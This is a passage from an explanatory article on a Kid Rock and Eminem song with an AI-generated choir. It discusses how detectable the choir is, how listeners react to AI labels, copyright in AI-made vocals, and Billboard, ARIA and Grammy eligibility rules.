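The listeners in that last finding judged whole songs, mostly by the lead singer, so the result may not apply to an AI choir. On "Heal My Faith" the lead voices are real and familiar. A choir also blends many voices, which hides the odd consonants and breaths that can expose a single AI singer. A fair test would play the same song with a human choir and with an AI choir. A gospel singer would probably do much better at it than a casual listener.

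Software is better than people at recognising fully generated songs. Darius Afchar and colleagues at Deezer reported in 2025 that a detector could distinguish real recordings from machine reconstructions with 99.8% accuracy. They later traced much of this success to the decoder that turns a generator's tokens into sound, which leaves small, regular frequency peaks that people don't notice. But they also warned that ordinary changes, such as shifting the pitch, could defeat a detector, and that it might miss songs from generators it wasn't trained on.

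An engineer who fits an AI choir into a finished song may well shift its pitch. The bigger problem is that the choir is only a small part of the sound. Suppose it is 12 decibels quieter than everything else and sings for one minute of a four-minute song:

- Choir's power compared with the rest: 10^(−12/10) ≈ 0.063
- Share of the sound while the choir sings: 0.063 ÷ 1.063 ≈ 5.9%
- Share of the whole song: about 1.5%

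A detector that averages over the full track would have very little AI-generated audio to detect. One that examines a few seconds at a time would have a better chance of detecting the choir during its passages. It could also separate the vocals first, but separation software also uses neural networks and may leave its own traces, which could make the detector mistake a human choir for an AI-generated one.

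The record company could check much more easily by running a detector on the choir's stem alone, which the producer presumably still has. Labels that want reliable AI credits could ask for stems when an artist delivers an album. Apple may not need stems, since the head of Apple Music, Oliver Schusser, told *Billboard* in April that its own system can identify which AI model made a track, though he did not say whether it works on backing vocals.

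### Whether a label would change how people hear the song

In the Ipsos survey for Deezer, 80% of respondents wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, and 40% of streaming users said they would skip it. Those answers concern songs with no human performers, so they are weak evidence of how many people would skip "Heal My Faith" because of its AI-generated choir.

In a psychology study, Daniel Shank and colleagues (2023) told listeners that an excerpt was by either a human or an AI composer. This made no difference to how much people liked electronic music, but they liked classical music less when told that AI had composed it. The researchers suggested that listeners are less surprised to learn that AI composed electronic music because it already sounds machine-made.

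If that is right, labeling music as AI-made should hurt gospel more than dance music, because few sounds are as human as a choir. The effect may be smaller when AI made only one part, but Shank's experiments varied who composed a whole piece, not who performed one part of it. A useful experiment would play "Heal My Faith" to three groups, telling one that the choir was human, another that it was AI, and the third nothing.

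Listening figures are also hard to interpret. Schusser said that fully AI-generated music makes up more than a third of what Apple Music receives but less than 0.5% of what people listen to. Most of these tracks come from unknown accounts without fans or promotion, and few people would hear them even if humans had made them, so the low share may not mean that listeners avoid AI.

A cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" by the producer Josh Fawaz, with AI-generated vocals and drums, spent 16 weeks in a top 20 of Australian singles. Fawaz only later updated the credits to disclose the AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework*. Some listeners therefore weren't told about the AI when they heard the song, and the chart run doesn't show whether they would have objected.

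Spotify says listeners dislike finding out that an apparently human artist is an AI persona. Fans of "Heal My Faith" who learned about the choir from a news story may have felt a milder form of this dislike. An AI credit on release day would have given them the same information without suggesting that Kid Rock had been caught.

### Who owns the words, the verse and the choir

In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't make someone the author of AI-generated material, because a prompt mostly conveys ideas and the system determines how to express them. The Office said repeated attempts don't change this and compared them to re-rolling dice. It had already refused to register a picture that the artist Jason Allen said took at least 624 prompts.

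Copyright protects what people create themselves, including lyrics, performances and creative changes to AI output. It can also protect an original arrangement of human and AI material. The Office cited a song by the country singer Randy Travis, who has had limited speech since a stroke, as an example of acceptable use. His producers used AI to recreate his voice from another singer's performance, and the Office registered the recording because AI was a tool and had not created the expression.

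In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a machine can't be an author under copyright law, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to take the case. Stephen Thaler, the computer scientist who brought it, had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture, so the ruling left open how much a person has to contribute to claim copyright in a work made with AI.

American law treats a song and a recording of it as separate works. The lyrics and tune of "Heal My Faith" belong to the people who wrote them, or to their publishers. If Kid Rock wrote the words and melody that the choir sings, copyright still protects them even though the voices are AI-generated. But if he asked for a choir and the music generator produced a counter-melody, nobody owns that counter-melody.

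Eminem's verse is the simplest part. He wrote and performed it, so copyright covers both the words and the recorded rap. His contracts determine who owns the recording.

Kid Rock's copyright claim is weakest for the sound of the choir. On the Copyright Office's reasoning, a prompt for a Southern Gospel choir gives him no copyright in the resulting voices, however well he described them. He would have a better claim if he uploaded a rough recording and his own melody or phrasing remained recognisable in the result. If he cut up several takes and arranged them creatively, copyright could protect only the arrangement. A contract with the generator's operator can pass on any rights the operator has, but it can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise.

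Another producer could in principle lift the choir off the record and put it into a new song without infringing any copyright in the sound of the voices. But bits of Kid Rock's voice or band would probably come with it, and he may own the choir's words and tune. Hiring a choir, at $4,772 for twelve singers at union scale, would have given him or his label a performance they could own and stop others from copying.

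Copyright should protect the finished recording as a whole, even though the AI-generated choir has no author. The recording contains two human lead performances, and somebody decided where the choir enters, how loud it is and what surrounds it.

The answer may differ in Britain, where copyright in a sound recording doesn't depend on originality and normally belongs to whoever arranged for the recording to be made. Someone could therefore own the choir recording there.

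One American rule does require disclosure, though not to listeners. Anyone who registers a work with the Copyright Office must declare AI-generated content that is more than trivial and exclude it from the claim. An AI-generated choir would almost certainly count as more than trivial. Registrations are public, so an application for "Heal My Faith" could eventually provide the written statement about the choir that has not appeared in the credits. Keeping prompts private, as Timbaland did out of concern about copyright, does not affect whether a person is the author of the result.

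### Charts and Grammys

*Billboard* had no rule that would have kept "Heal My Faith" off its charts. Stereogum reported in August that AI-generated music could still chart in the US, and that "Rubberz", an AI-generated track by Fenix Flexin, had reached the Hot 100. "Heal My Faith", a human duet with an AI choir, reached No. 38 on the Christian chart.

*Billboard* promised that month to identify the songs on its charts that use AI. It has used Deezer's detector for this and expects help from Luminate, the company that supplies its chart data. But Luminate (2026) defines "AI Generated" as fully AI-created, and warns that a song without the label may still use AI. These tools would probably miss "Heal My Faith". *Billboard* hardly needs them here, because Kid Rock told the magazine that he had used Suno on the album.

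Australia has a stricter rule, which the song should also meet. The record industry association ARIA (2026) bars wholly AI-generated tracks from its charts and awards but accepts AI "in a supporting role". RouteNote's *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts?* (2026) reports an ARIA example close to Kid Rock's case, in which a track with an AI lead vocal is ineligible but one with a human lead and AI backing vocals could still qualify. Fawaz's "Like a Prayer" did not qualify under the new rule.

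It is less clear whether the choice of tool matters in Australia. ARIA's announcement lists only two conditions for songs that use AI: people must have made a substantial part of the recording, and nobody may have manipulated the streams or the chart. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*, adds that the AI service must be legal. ARIA also says that its chart data suppliers must act lawfully, which may be how it intends to deal with unlicensed generators.

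The AI tool would be the main obstacle to charting under rules that Universal, Sony, Warner and several independent companies proposed in July for charts worldwide. *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards* (Houghton, 2026) describes three tests: the AI service must be licensed and authorised, the track must be substantially human-made, and there must be no manipulation. The labels also want artists to disclose their use of AI (Complete Music Update, *Record labels come together to propose rules*, 2026).

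"Heal My Faith" easily passes the test of human involvement. If the choir came from Suno, whether the song passes the first test could depend on which version was used. Warner has settled with Suno, as ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) notes, but Universal and Sony object even to Suno's newer models. Universal therefore backs a rule that could disqualify a song by one of its biggest artists because of the backing vocals. IFPI began applying the principles to its own charts on 30 July, but *Billboard* has not adopted them.

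The Grammys have allowed some AI since 2023, when the Recording Academy adopted rules under which only people can win and a work with no human authorship is ineligible. The human contribution must be meaningful and relate to the category. Kid Rock and Eminem could enter a performance category based on their own vocals, and a songwriting category if people wrote the words and music. The choir would be a bigger problem in a category for arrangements if Kid Rock left the harmonies to the music generator. Because the song came out in October, it would normally be considered for the 2028 awards.
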